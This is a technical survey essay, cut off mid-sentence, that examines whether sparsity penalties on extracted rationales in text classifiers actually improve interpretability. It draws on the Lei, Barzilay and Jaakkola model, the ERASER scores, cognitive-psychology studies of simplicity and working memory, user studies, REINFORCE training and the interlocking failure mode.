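# Sparsity penalties on extracted rationales as a proxy for interpretability

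## The assumption that a short extract is an understandable one

Rationale extraction is a way to build text classifiers that show the evidence for their predictions. The model selects a few words from a text, predicts a label or score from those words alone, and outputs them as the reason for the prediction. Researchers usually train such models with a sparsity penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with the number of selected words. They do so partly because they believe that people find short extracts easier to understand, which would make brevity a proxy for interpretability.

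A rationale is a subset of the input's words, offered as the reason for a prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduces its method with a beer review that describes the beer's colour, limited carbonation and caramel aroma, and gives it five stars for look and four for smell. A model that predicts the five stars for look should also select the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as its rationale.

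The design uses two neural networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector takes in the whole review and outputs a mask, a string of zeros and ones with one digit for each word. This review has about sixty words, and its mask has six ones in a row, for the six words of the phrase, and zeros everywhere else. The selection rate, the share of the text that the mask keeps, is therefore about 10%. The predictor receives only the words marked with a one and outputs the rating. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026), a recent version of the design, replaces every unselected word with a vector of zeros, which removes all of its content. Lei and colleagues called the selector a generator and the predictor an encoder, and other papers use other names. The selector is trained without labels for the correct words. It learns from the predictor's errors and from penalties on long or scattered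 selections.

### Where the word "rationale" comes from

The word "rationale" is older than the method of extracting rationales with a sparsity penalty. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators read film reviews labelled positive or negative and highlight the phrases that gave a reason to see the film or to avoid it. They called these phrases rationales. Their aim was to get more out of expensive human labelling, not to explain the classifier. They made copies of each review, each with a rationale deleted, and trained a classifier to be less confident of the label on a copy than on the original.

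The guidelines asked annotators to mark enough to support the label convincingly. They did not ask for the shortest possible evidence, and they told annotators, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." One of the three authors marked 1,800 reviews this way, averaging 8.55 phrases per review.

In 2007 a rationale was a person's reason for their own judgement. Lei and colleagues kept the word in 2016, but in their model it means the words one network selects, offered as the reason for another network's output, and no human rationales are used in training. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue against the term partly for this reason. They prefer "highlight" because "rationalization" attributes a human kind of intent to the selection, and the model may have nothing that corresponds to it. Calling the selected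 words a rationale partly assumes that they are reasons, which a researcher would have to show.

Extracted rationales also differ from reasons that people write in their own words. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives the example of judging whether two sentences contradict each other, one about a dog running on a track and the other about the same dog running around its yard. A person can explain the contradiction by writing that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. No selection of words from the two sentences could state that fact. An extract can only include words such as "track" and "yard", from which the reader has to infer the explanation.

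A method more similar to rationale extraction uses a separate procedure to highlight words after the prediction. An ordinary classifier reads the whole text and makes a prediction, then the procedure gives each word an importance score, for instance by deleting the word and measuring how much the prediction changes. LIME, a popular tool, makes many altered copies of the text, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a simple model to the results. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that such techniques apply broadly because they don't require changing or retraining the classifier. Their weakness is that the highlight only estimates which words mattered. Because the classifier had access to every word, the highest-scoring words may not be the ones that determined its prediction.

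A select-then-predict model seems to remove this doubt, because its selector passes only the selected words to its predictor. For this reason, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) wrote in *ERASER* that such models provide faithful explanations "by construction".

### The argument and its premises

Lei and colleagues required the words selected as a rationale to be interpretable and to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. A researcher can test sufficiency by running the predictor on the extract. Lei and colleagues gave no test for interpretability and instead wrote, "We will assume that a short selection is interpretable". The task is then to optimise sufficiency under a limit on the number of words.

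The paper's experiments did not test this assumption, because neither measured whether people understood short extracts better than long ones. The experiment on beer reviews measured whether the selected words lay in sentences about the right aspect of the beer. The experiment on questions from a technical forum measured whether an extract could replace the full question in a search for similar ones. Length was still an attractive measure because training needs a number to minimise, and the ones in a mask are easy to count.

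The habit has lasted. *TEFM* (2026), a method for structured data, penalises the total weight of its mask "to encourage compact explanations". Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, identified two beliefs behind the practice, one about what the predictor uses and one about what readers prefer. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

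1. People understand a short selection more easily than a long one.
2. If the predictor sees only the selection and still predicts well, the selection contains the model's reasons.
3. So a model that minimises the length of its selections while keeping its accuracy is an interpretable model.

Premise 1 is a claim about readers, so only evidence about readers can settle it. Shen and colleagues pointed out that human studies had not validated it, and ran one. The premise is also too weak to support the conclusion. Even if short extracts are generally easier to understand than long ones, the shortest may not be the easiest. Lei and colleagues themselves chose the penalty's strength so that the extracts came out "neither too long nor too short".

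Premise 2 is a claim about the networks. On a modest reading, the design makes it nearly true, since the predictor received only the selected words. But the model also includes the selector, which received the whole text. Why the selector marked these six words and left out the other fifty-odd is also part of how the model reached its answer, and the extract does not contain that part. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise researchers to treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verification, using the same tests they would apply to highlights computed after the fact.

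The premises can fail separately. A reader may understand an extract even though it has little to do with how the model decided. An extract may also show exactly what the predictor used but be useless to the reader, because the words make little sense outside their sentence.

One argument for a length limit needs no premise about readers. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) observes that without a limit, the whole text is a trivial solution that suffices for the prediction but explains nothing. Someone who rejects premise 1 would therefore still want some limit. But this argument only supports stopping the selector from returning everything, not imposing the tightest limit that keeps accuracy acceptable.

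### Four properties that can come apart

Yu and colleagues listed three conditions for a good rationale, two of which concern information. The third, compactness, limits the number of selected words and the number of switches between selected and unselected text. The mask for the beer review has six selected words and two switches.

**Sufficiency** means that the rationale alone gives nearly the same prediction as the full input. Strict sufficiency requires each label to have the same probability given the rationale as given the full input.

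A rationale is **comprehensive** if the rest of the input, called the complement, does not support the prediction. Formally, the label must be more uncertain given only the complement than given only the rationale, by at least some fixed margin.

DeYoung and colleagues turned both conditions into scores for a single prediction. Write p(·) for the probability that the model gives to the label it originally predicted:

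- sufficiency score = p(full text) − p(rationale alone), where lower is better
- comprehensiveness score = p(full text) − p(complement), where higher is better

Jacovi and Goldberg define the remaining two properties. **Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and **plausibility** is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers often measure plausibility by the explanation's overlap with words that human annotators have marked.

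A sixteen-word film review from Wiegreffe and Marasović shows how sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ. The reviewer calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds "I'm not going to waste any more words on it". The first phrase alone is a sufficient rationale because it shows that the review is negative. It is not comprehensive, because the remark about wasting words is negative too. For example, a classifier might give the negative label a probability of 0.98 on the full review, 0.97 on the two words alone and 0.90 on the rest of the review. The sufficiency score is then 0.01, which is excellent, and the comprehensiveness score is 0.08, which is poor. Making the rationale comprehensive requires adding "waste any more words on it", which lengthens it from two words to eight, and a length penalty discourages that addition.

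Suppose also that this classifier uses the word "waste" wherever it occurs, and uses words like "horrendous" only when "waste" is missing. On the full review, it used "waste". If a tool highlights "extraordinarily horrendous" as the explanation, it misidentifies the words the classifier used on the full review. The highlight is still plausible to any reader, and it passes the sufficiency test because the classifier also outputs "negative" when given only those two words.

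A rationale can also be faithful but implausible. Dai and Goebel imagine a model that predicts cancer from a radiology report and selects the hospital's name as its rationale, because biased training data linked that hospital to the diagnosis. No doctor would find this plausible, but Dai and Goebel argue that it is a good rationale because it accurately reflects what the model learned and shows people that they should not rely on the prediction. That seems right if the goal is to catch a bad model. It also means that agreement with human marking is not a test of faithfulness. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is probably more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not match how the model reached it.

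Researchers disagree about how far the two scores measure faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the field regards a highlight as faithful if it is both sufficient and comprehensive. Sun is more cautious and treats the scores as specific diagnostic tests. Deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the training data or remove useful context, and each test measures only one way the prediction depends on the words. This caution seems warranted, since the imaginary classifier above easily passes the sufficiency test.

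Sun also separates plausibility from utility, which is whether an explanation helps a person reach some goal, such as judging when to accept the model's answer. Utility is closer to the benefit described in premise 1, and it too can exist without faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust the highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would misstate what the model had used.

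### BeerAdvocate and ERASER

Much of the research on extracted rationales uses reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, collected 1,586,259 of them, each with ratings for feel, look, smell, taste and overall impression. After anonymous crowd workers did little better than chance at labeling which aspect each sentence discusses, the researchers hired two annotators for their knowledge of beer, who labeled about 1,000 reviews. These labels do not identify the words that justify a rating. Wiegreffe and Marasović left the collection out of their 2021 survey of datasets because it had been retracted.

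ERASER is a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues assembled from seven datasets with rationales marked by people. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking factual claims and reading reports of clinical trials, and the average input length ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens (words or pieces of words) across the datasets. The benchmark measures how well a model's rationales agree with the human marking, and uses sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores to measure their faithfulness. For models that select words outright, however, DeYoung and colleagues reported only agreement. They viewed such models as "inherently faithful", so they assumed premise 2 in the benchmark's first comparisons.

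## Why shorter explanations are expected to be easier to understand

Premise 1, that people understand a short selection more easily than a long one, is hard to deny when the lengths differ greatly. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, find it hard to imagine anyone interpreting a decision tree with 5,000 nodes as easily as one with five. COMPAS, a proprietary formula that American courts consult about bail, sentencing and parole, is a real example. It can require more than 130 variables, and Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, report that typing errors in those variables influence outcomes. They add that a sparse decision tree with a couple of variables seems to predict reoffending just as accurately. A defendant's lawyer can check a couple of entries for mistakes much more easily than 130.

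Designers of rationale extraction must decide how much text to keep, such as six words of a beer review or fifteen. Three arguments might favour the shorter rationale: people can hold only a few things in mind, they like simple explanations, and longer explanations take more time to read and check. Only the third has much direct support from experiments in which people used explanations of a model.

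### Working memory

Machine learning papers often justify sparsity by citing a psychological limit on how many things people can handle at once. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls sparsity a useful measure of interpretability for structured data because people can handle at most seven plus or minus two "cognitive entities" at once. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) repeats the figure. It comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), in which the psychologist Miller reviewed three kinds of experiment where a number near seven recurred.

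In one kind of experiment, listeners heard a single tone and had to say which of several known tones it was. They rarely made mistakes with four tones but often did with five or more. In another, people saw a pattern of dots for a fifth of a second and reported how many there were. They made no errors with up to five or six dots. The third kind measured memory span by having listeners repeat a list read aloud at one item per second. They could repeat about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable English words.

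None of these tasks required anyone to understand an explanation. Miller also warned that treating the three limits as aspects of one process is "a fundamental mistake", and suspected that the number seven recurred by coincidence.

For text, the more useful part of Miller's paper is its argument that memory span is measured in chunks, or familiar units, and hardly depends on how much information each chunk holds. One experimenter, Sidney Smith, practised renaming groups of binary digits as single numbers until he could repeat about 40 binary digits in a row.

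The rationale from the beer review, "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", has six words, but to a fluent reader it is probably one or two chunks. Six words from six different sentences would be closer to six chunks, yet a penalty on the number of words is the same for both. If the reason for brevity is working memory, it supports penalizing scattered selections more than long ones. Memory limits may not matter much in either case, because a rationale stays on the screen and the reader can reread it.

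The number is also in dispute. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, puts the limit at about three or four items when a person must attend to all of them at once. Miller told Cowan by email that he had commented on his 1956 paper only occasionally, when someone "who apparently hadn't read it" over-generalised its conclusions. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, were still comparing a four-unit model with a seven-unit one. This literature does not give designers a maximum number of words for an explanation.

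### The preference for simple explanations

People seem to like simple explanations, at least when simple means having few causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, had students diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease always causes both symptoms, while two other diseases cause one each. In the first experiment, which had 48 participants across two conditions, 96% of those who read this scenario found the single disease the most satisfying explanation.

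They may have assumed that one disease is more likely than two. Lombrozo therefore told 144 other students how common each disease was. In the most lopsided version, 50 of the 750 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two, so Treda was ten times as likely to have both of those. More than a third of the students still chose the single disease. Across all versions, the students as a group behaved as if the one-disease explanation started out about four times as probable as the two-disease explanation. In a further experiment, people who committed to a simple but unlikely explanation later overestimated how common the single disease was.

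This is good evidence of a preference, but it only partly supports premise 1. Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes rather than words, so a single disease would still be the simpler explanation even if it took a long paragraph to describe. In the film review from the previous section, "extraordinarily horrendous" and "waste any more words on it" are two signs of the same opinion, not rival diagnoses, and the alien experiments don't show whether readers would rather see one sign or both.

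The preference for simple explanations also depends on how causes and effects are connected. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* describes a study in which 544 adults compared a simple and a complex explanation under one of three causal structures. The preference for simplicity was strongest when one or two causes explained two independent effects. It was modest when the choice was between a single cause and a pair of causes that jointly produced one effect. Under the third structure, participants preferred the complex explanation.

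An explanation that satisfies people may leave them worse informed, as it did for the students who chose the diagnosis that was ten times less likely. Neuroscience News reports related work by the psychologist Vrantsidis, with Lombrozo, on when simplicity misleads people. Vrantsidis advises people to consider causes that an explanation doesn't mention. Short rationales fit poorly with this advice because they leave out most of the text.

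### The cost of reading and checking

Lage and colleagues directly measured how much harder longer explanations are to use. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and presented them as the reasoning of a machine learning system. The system recommended meals to aliens in one version and medicines in the other, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to work out what the system would recommend, check whether a given recommendation agreed with them, and judge whether changing one input would change the recommendation.

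The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and assigned 150 to each of six experiments. They analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not stall for more than five minutes on a question. The experiments varied the size of the explanation, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same input condition appeared in the rules. A regression on the time taken for correct answers gave these estimates:

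| What the researchers varied | Levels | Extra seconds per unit (medicines) | Extra seconds per unit (meals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of rules | 2, 5, 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Terms in each rule's output | 2, 5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| New concepts | 1, 3, 5 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Appearances of each input condition | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Going from two lines to ten therefore added about eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both versions, and repetition had no significant effect in either. Length had a significant effect in only one version after a correction for multiple tests. Lage and colleagues write that it was the meals version, but their p-values are far lower for the medicines version, so they probably swapped the two.

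The experiment on concepts also compared two layouts. One kept the rules short by defining each concept on its own line and referring to it by name. The other put the whole condition in the rules. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster with the second layout, although its lines were longer. Shortening a line evidently saves no time if the reader has to look up a definition to use it.

None of these variations had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they suspect that any effect therefore appeared in response time instead. Screening out people who failed the practice questions may also have hidden some errors. So the study shows that longer explanations slow down competent readers who are trying to be accurate, but not that these readers understand less. Participants also rated longer explanations as harder to use, but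 the researchers point out that these workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, which could have affected the ratings.

Some earlier studies that Lage and colleagues review favour longer explanations. Kulesza and colleagues found that people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. Bussone and colleagues found that, in systems that advise clinicians, overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much, while short or absent ones prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

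How easily people understand an explanation depends on its form as well as its size. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared ways to present a model. According to Lage and colleagues, people in its credit-scoring task preferred decision tables and answered more accurately with them than with the alternatives. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* criticises reducing comprehensibility to complexity, because this can produce over-simple models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) adds that a typical example of a category can contain far more information than a single feature, so people may not be able to handle similar numbers of each.

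*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) examines whether people believe a rule, which is separate from how easily they understand it. A long rule could take more time to read and still convince more people, because it gives more reasons for its conclusion.

### Two features against eight

The best evidence for premise 1 outside text comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). It reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, in which people estimated apartment prices, mostly with the help of a simple linear model. In the first, 1,250 people saw the same apartments, described by the same eight features. A comparison group had no model, and everyone else saw the same predicted prices. Some learned that the model used only the number of bathrooms and the square footage,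 others that it used all eight features. Half of those with a model saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and the rest did not.

People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict, which is a real gain in understanding. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices. But this understanding did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by accepting the model's price, yet the estimates of those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were no closer to that price than the estimates of those who saw the eight-feature black box.

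The researchers also tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it didn't account for the ratio of bedrooms to bathrooms. In the first and second experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected this error less than people who saw a black box. The number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistake.

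The effect did not always appear. In a third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who saw coefficients then corrected its errors about as well as the others. In the fourth, with 800 people, the effect came back, but it essentially disappeared when the researchers added a message saying the apartment was unusual.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people failed to notice the strange apartment because of information overload, as they were busy with the coefficients. An unplanned analysis is consistent with this. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices. This supports showing people less. But the fourth experiment used only two-feature models, so even two coefficients were enough to distract people from the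 odd apartment. Six highlighted words might distract a reader from the rest of a review in the same way.

### A sparse model and a sparse selection

These experiments tested sparse models, whereas a sparsity penalty on rationales produces sparse selections. A sparse model uses the same few features for every input, so someone who has learned that the apartment model adds $350,000 per bathroom can apply this to the next apartment. A sparse selection contains few words from one input, and the selector chooses again for each new text. It may pick six words about colour from one beer review and six different words from the next, and over a thousand reviews it could use thousands of different words. Both the selector and the predictor may also be large neural networks.

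*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* argues that a short explanation of one decision can be enough even if the whole model is complex, because people mostly care about decisions that affect them. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan. But someone who has to decide whether to rely on a model next month needs to know more than which few factors mattered in one case. The paper proposes its measure of sparsity for single decisions mainly for tabular data in which each feature is meaningful.

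In the apartment study, the two-feature black box is the closest thing to a select-then-predict model. People in that group knew which two facts the model used but not how it combined them. Someone who reads a rationale is in a roughly similar but weaker position, because the apartment model used the same two features every time. The two-feature model was easiest to predict when people could also see its coefficients, so the gain in understanding came from combining few features with visible calculations. A sparsity penalty on words provides only a version of the few features.

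### Words as features

Rudin and colleagues are among the strongest advocates of sparse models, but they regard sparsity as one useful component of interpretability among several. Another is requiring a prediction to move in only one direction as a variable increases. In their general formula, training minimises the prediction error plus a constant times an interpretability penalty, which the designer chooses to suit the domain. A penalty on the length of a rationale is one example.

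Some researchers usually include sparsity in what they mean by interpretability for tabular data, such as a patient's age and number of past strokes, but generally not for photographs. They question whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. They group text with images and sound as "raw" data, in which a single pixel or word is not useful on its own.

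Text probably lies between tables and images in how much a single feature means on its own, so it is risky to carry over results from either. "Horrendous" in a film review is informative by itself in a way that no pixel is. But "not" and "it" are nearly useless without their neighbours, and many words change meaning with context. "Light" in a beer review could describe the colour, the body or the alcohol content, whereas an age of 70 in a table means the same thing whichever other columns a designer removes.

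Readers will probably get through six words faster than fifteen, but whether they understand the prediction better depends on which nine words the selector dropped. Cutting repetition saves time and loses nothing, but if the selector cuts a negation or the noun that an adjective described, the reader has to guess at the missing context and may quickly reach the wrong conclusion. Experiments with rules about aliens and apartment prices can't measure how often that happens. That requires experiments on text, such as the one Shen and colleagues ran on rationale length.

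## Training selection and prediction together: the model of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola

The words a selector drops depend on how researchers train it. In their main 2016 experiment, Lei and colleagues trained their selector using only beer reviews and star ratings.

### From a review to a rating

The selector first turns each word of the review into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Two recurrent networks then process the vectors, one from the first word to the last and the other from the last to the first. A recurrent network updates an internal state at every word, so the two states at a given word together summarise the text on both sides of it. From these states the selector computes the probability that the word belongs in the rationale:

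p(z_t = 1 | x) = σ(W[→h_t ; ←h_t] + b)

Here x is the review, z_t is the mask's digit for word t, and →h_t and ←h_t are the two states at that word. Training adjusts the weights W and the constant b, and the function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

Lei and colleagues built two versions of the selector. The independent version draws each digit separately, so the probability of a whole mask is the product of the probabilities of its digits. It takes context into account, but it can't select a phrase as a unit or skip a word because it picked the same word earlier. The recurrent version draws the digits in order, and each probability also depends on the digits before it, so the selector can finish a phrase it has begun.

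The predictor is another recurrent network. It processes only the selected words, and its final state gives a rating between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for five stars. The prediction loss is the squared error:

L(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖²

In this formula, enc(z, x) is the rating that the predictor computes from the selected words, and y is the reviewer's rating. A prediction of four stars for a five-star review is off by 0.2, which gives a loss of 0.04.

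### The price of a word

If this were the whole loss, the selector could keep the entire review. Lei and colleagues therefore add a regulariser, a term that depends only on the mask:

Ω(z) = λ1‖z‖ + λ2 Σ|z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first part is the sparsity penalty, in which ‖z‖ is the number of ones in the mask. The second part is a continuity penalty, which counts the switches between selected and unselected words, since |z_t − z_{t−1}| is 1 where neighbouring digits differ and 0 elsewhere. The constants λ1 and λ2 set how much each selected word and each switch add to the total penalty.

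For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues tried values of λ1 from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and made λ2 twice as large. With λ1 = 0.0003 and λ2 = 0.0006, two possible rationales cost:

- one six-word phrase inside a review: 6 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0030
- three scattered words: 3 × 0.0003 + 6 × 0.0006 = 0.0045

The penalty for the three scattered words is 1.5 times that for the six-word phrase. Adding a neighbouring word to the phrase raises the penalty by 0.0003, while adding an isolated word raises it by 0.0015. The objective therefore favours phrases as well as brevity, which is consistent with the idea that readers remember chunks rather than words.

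Another word is worth keeping only if it lowers the squared error by more than the penalty it adds. Suppose the prediction is off by half a star, or 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, so that the squared error is 0.0100. One more neighbouring word adds a penalty of 0.0003, so it is worth keeping if it brings the squared error below 0.0097, an improvement of less than a hundredth of a star. But once the prediction is within 0.08 stars of the true rating, the whole squared error is smaller than 0.0003, and no further word is worth keeping, however relevant it is. The selector applies the same learned weights to every review, so this trade-off holds only on average.

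The continuity penalty can also lead the selector to include useless words. Suppose it has picked two phrases with three words between them. Including those words adds 0.0009 to the total penalty, but it also removes two switches, which subtracts 0.0012. The total therefore falls even if the three words do nothing for the prediction. With these weights, the same is true of any gap of one to three words, so readers can't assume that the predictor needed every word of such a rationale.

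### Why training needs samples

The total loss of a mask is its prediction loss plus its regulariser. Since the selector draws masks at random, Lei and colleagues minimise the expected total loss, which is the sum of every possible mask's total loss weighted by the mask's probability. The average review in the collection has about 145 words and so has 2^145 possible masks, or roughly 4 × 10^43, which is too many to run the predictor on them all.

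The usual method for training neural networks doesn't work on a single mask either. It calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss. But if a tiny change raises a word's probability from 0.60 to 0.61, the digit the selector has already drawn stays the same, and so does the loss.

Lei and colleagues get around both problems with a short derivation. Write θ for the selector's parameters. For any particular mask, the cost doesn't depend on θ, only the mask's probability does. The gradient of the expected cost is therefore

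Σ_z cost(z) · ∂p(z|x)/∂θ

The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p. That allows the substitution of p(z|x) · ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ for ∂p(z|x)/∂θ, which gives

Σ_z p(z|x) · cost(z) · ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ = E[cost(z) · ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ]

The right-hand side is an average over masks, weighted by how often the selector draws them, so we can estimate it by drawing a few masks, calculating the quantity in brackets for each and taking the mean. This is a form of REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992 for reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards instead of correct answers. The predictor is easier to train because its loss for a given mask changes smoothly with its parameters, so we can use the ordinary gradient, averaged over the same few masks.

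Suppose the selector draws the six-word phrase and the predictor's squared error is 0.0050, for a total loss of 0.0080. On another draw, it picks three scattered words and the squared error is 0.0200, for a total loss of 0.0245. The update pushes down the log-probability of the scattered mask about three times as hard as that of the phrase. Over many draws, probability moves towards masks with lower loss.

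The estimate is noisy because each mask receives a single loss, shared by all 145 or so decisions in it. If a mask combines one useful word with five useless ones, its loss doesn't show which word was useful, and only many sampled masks can reveal it. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, describe this training as high in variance and especially sensitive to its settings.

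### Results on beer reviews

Reviewers who like one aspect of a beer usually like the others. The average correlation between two ratings in the collection is 63.5%, and Lei and colleagues expected this to make the model mix up aspects, since a sentence about smell also helps to predict the rating for look. For each aspect, they therefore fitted a linear regression that predicts its rating from the other four, and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors for training. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect out of about 1.58 million. They excluded taste because its correlation with the overall rating was above 50% even in the selected reviews.

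They compared their selectors with two baselines. The first was a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that gives each word or pair of words a fixed weight. They selected the words and pairs with the highest weights. The second was an attention model, a neural network that averages over the whole text, giving some words more weight than others. The table shows precision, the percentage of selected words that were in a sentence about the right aspect.

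| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention model | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Independent selector | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Recurrent selector | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All four methods selected about 7% of the words for smell and palate. For appearance they selected 13%, except the recurrent selector, which selected 14%. The two selectors differed by at most 1.5 points, so drawing the digits in order added little to the final result, although it sped up learning.

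These are large gains over the baselines, and the selectors achieved them without labelled rationales. For comparison, *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that humans marked about 18% of a review's text as relevant to appearance, so picking text at random would give a precision of roughly 18%.

The test was lenient, however, because the annotators had labelled whole sentences. Even "the" counted as correct if its sentence was about the right aspect, so a selector could achieve perfect precision by taking a run of words from the right sentence. The continuity penalty encourages such runs, and neither baseline had one. Precision also ignores relevant words that the selector missed.

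The prediction results support the claim that the rationales are sufficient. The best network using the full text had a mean squared error of 0.0087, or a typical error of just under half a star. Models that used only a small share of the words did almost as well.

No readers took part, so a precision of 96% at a selection rate of 14% does not establish whether 14% is a good rationale length for any reader.

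### Results on forum questions

The second experiment used AskUbuntu, a forum for questions about the Ubuntu operating system. The task was to rank 20 candidate questions by similarity to a given question. Lei and colleagues tested whether a rationale from the given question could replace its full text. They scored the rankings with mean average precision, which is higher when the truly similar questions rank higher.

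The full body of the question scored 53.0 on the test set, and three of the four selector runs beat it. The independent selector scored 53.6 when it kept 9.7% of the words and 52.6 when it kept 19.7%. The recurrent selector scored 54.6 with 11.6% of the words and 55.6 with 32.8%. The titles that users wrote for their questions scored highest, at 60.0, and made up only about 10% of the text.

Cutting irrelevant detail evidently helped the search, but the best rationales still kept a third of the words. The shorter selection improved results for the independent selector and worsened them for the recurrent one. Some of the extracts were error messages, which rarely appear in titles. They help a search engine match technical problems, but a person who wants to know what the question is about would probably prefer the title.

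Lei and colleagues also used values of λ1, the penalty for each selected word, between 0.008 and 0.015, at least 20 times as high as for beer. The two tasks measure prediction error on different scales, so a value of λ1 that gives short rationales in one may have almost no effect in the other.

### How both networks can settle on the wrong words

The selector learns from the predictor which words are useful, and the predictor learns only from the words the selector chooses. If both start badly, neither gets the feedback it needs to improve. Yu and colleagues named this problem interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021).

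Their example is a text of two sentences, from which the selector must choose one. Sentence 1 is the better evidence. The predictor can specialise in either sentence, and the losses are:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is a loss of 1. But suppose the selector picks sentence 2 and the predictor has adapted to it, for a loss of 2. If only the selector switches to sentence 1, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor has never learned to use that sentence. If only the predictor switches, the loss rises to 20. Both therefore stay with sentence 2.

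Training can lead the selector to the worse sentence even if it starts with no preference. Let q be the probability that the selector picks sentence 1. The average loss is 20 − 19q with a predictor fitted to sentence 1, and 2 + 8q with a predictor fitted to sentence 2. If the predictor always adapts to whichever sentence gives the lower loss, it fits sentence 2 when q is below 2/3. The loss then falls as q falls, so training drives q down to zero. A selector that starts at q = 1/2 therefore ends up always picking sentence 2, the worse one.

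Yu and colleagues proved that the loss is always a concave function of the selection policy when the predictor is the best one for each policy, meaning that it bulges upwards between the extremes. In the example, the average loss for any fixed predictor is a straight line in q, and taking the lowest of several straight lines at each point always gives a concave curve. Its low points are at the ends, where the selector always makes the same choice, and training can settle at the wrong end. The sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because it is the same for two sentences of equal length.

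To provoke the problem in real text, Yu and colleagues first trained the predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review. Opening sentences are usually about appearance, so they almost never contain the right evidence for smell or palate. They then trained both networks together and measured the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of human-marked words that the selector found). With 10 passes of this initial training, the method of Lei and colleagues still reached an F1 of 61.5 for smell. With 20 passes, F1 was 11.0, and the selector chose the opening sentence in 80.5% of reviews.

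For palate, the selector chose the opening sentence of every review, and F1 was 0.6. The predictor still classified 75.6% of the reviews correctly, compared with 83.8% after ordinary training. Reviewers who like a beer's look tend to like its feel as well, so a sentence about the wrong aspect is still fairly good evidence for the label. A select-then-predict model can therefore produce short rationales, be reasonably accurate and use only the words it shows, even when those words are about something else. The rationales correctly showed the words the predictor used, but the selector did not select the better evidence available because of how training had begun.

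Newer measurements suggest that selectors commit themselves early in ordinary training too. Liu and colleagues split the loss of a classifier into two parts:

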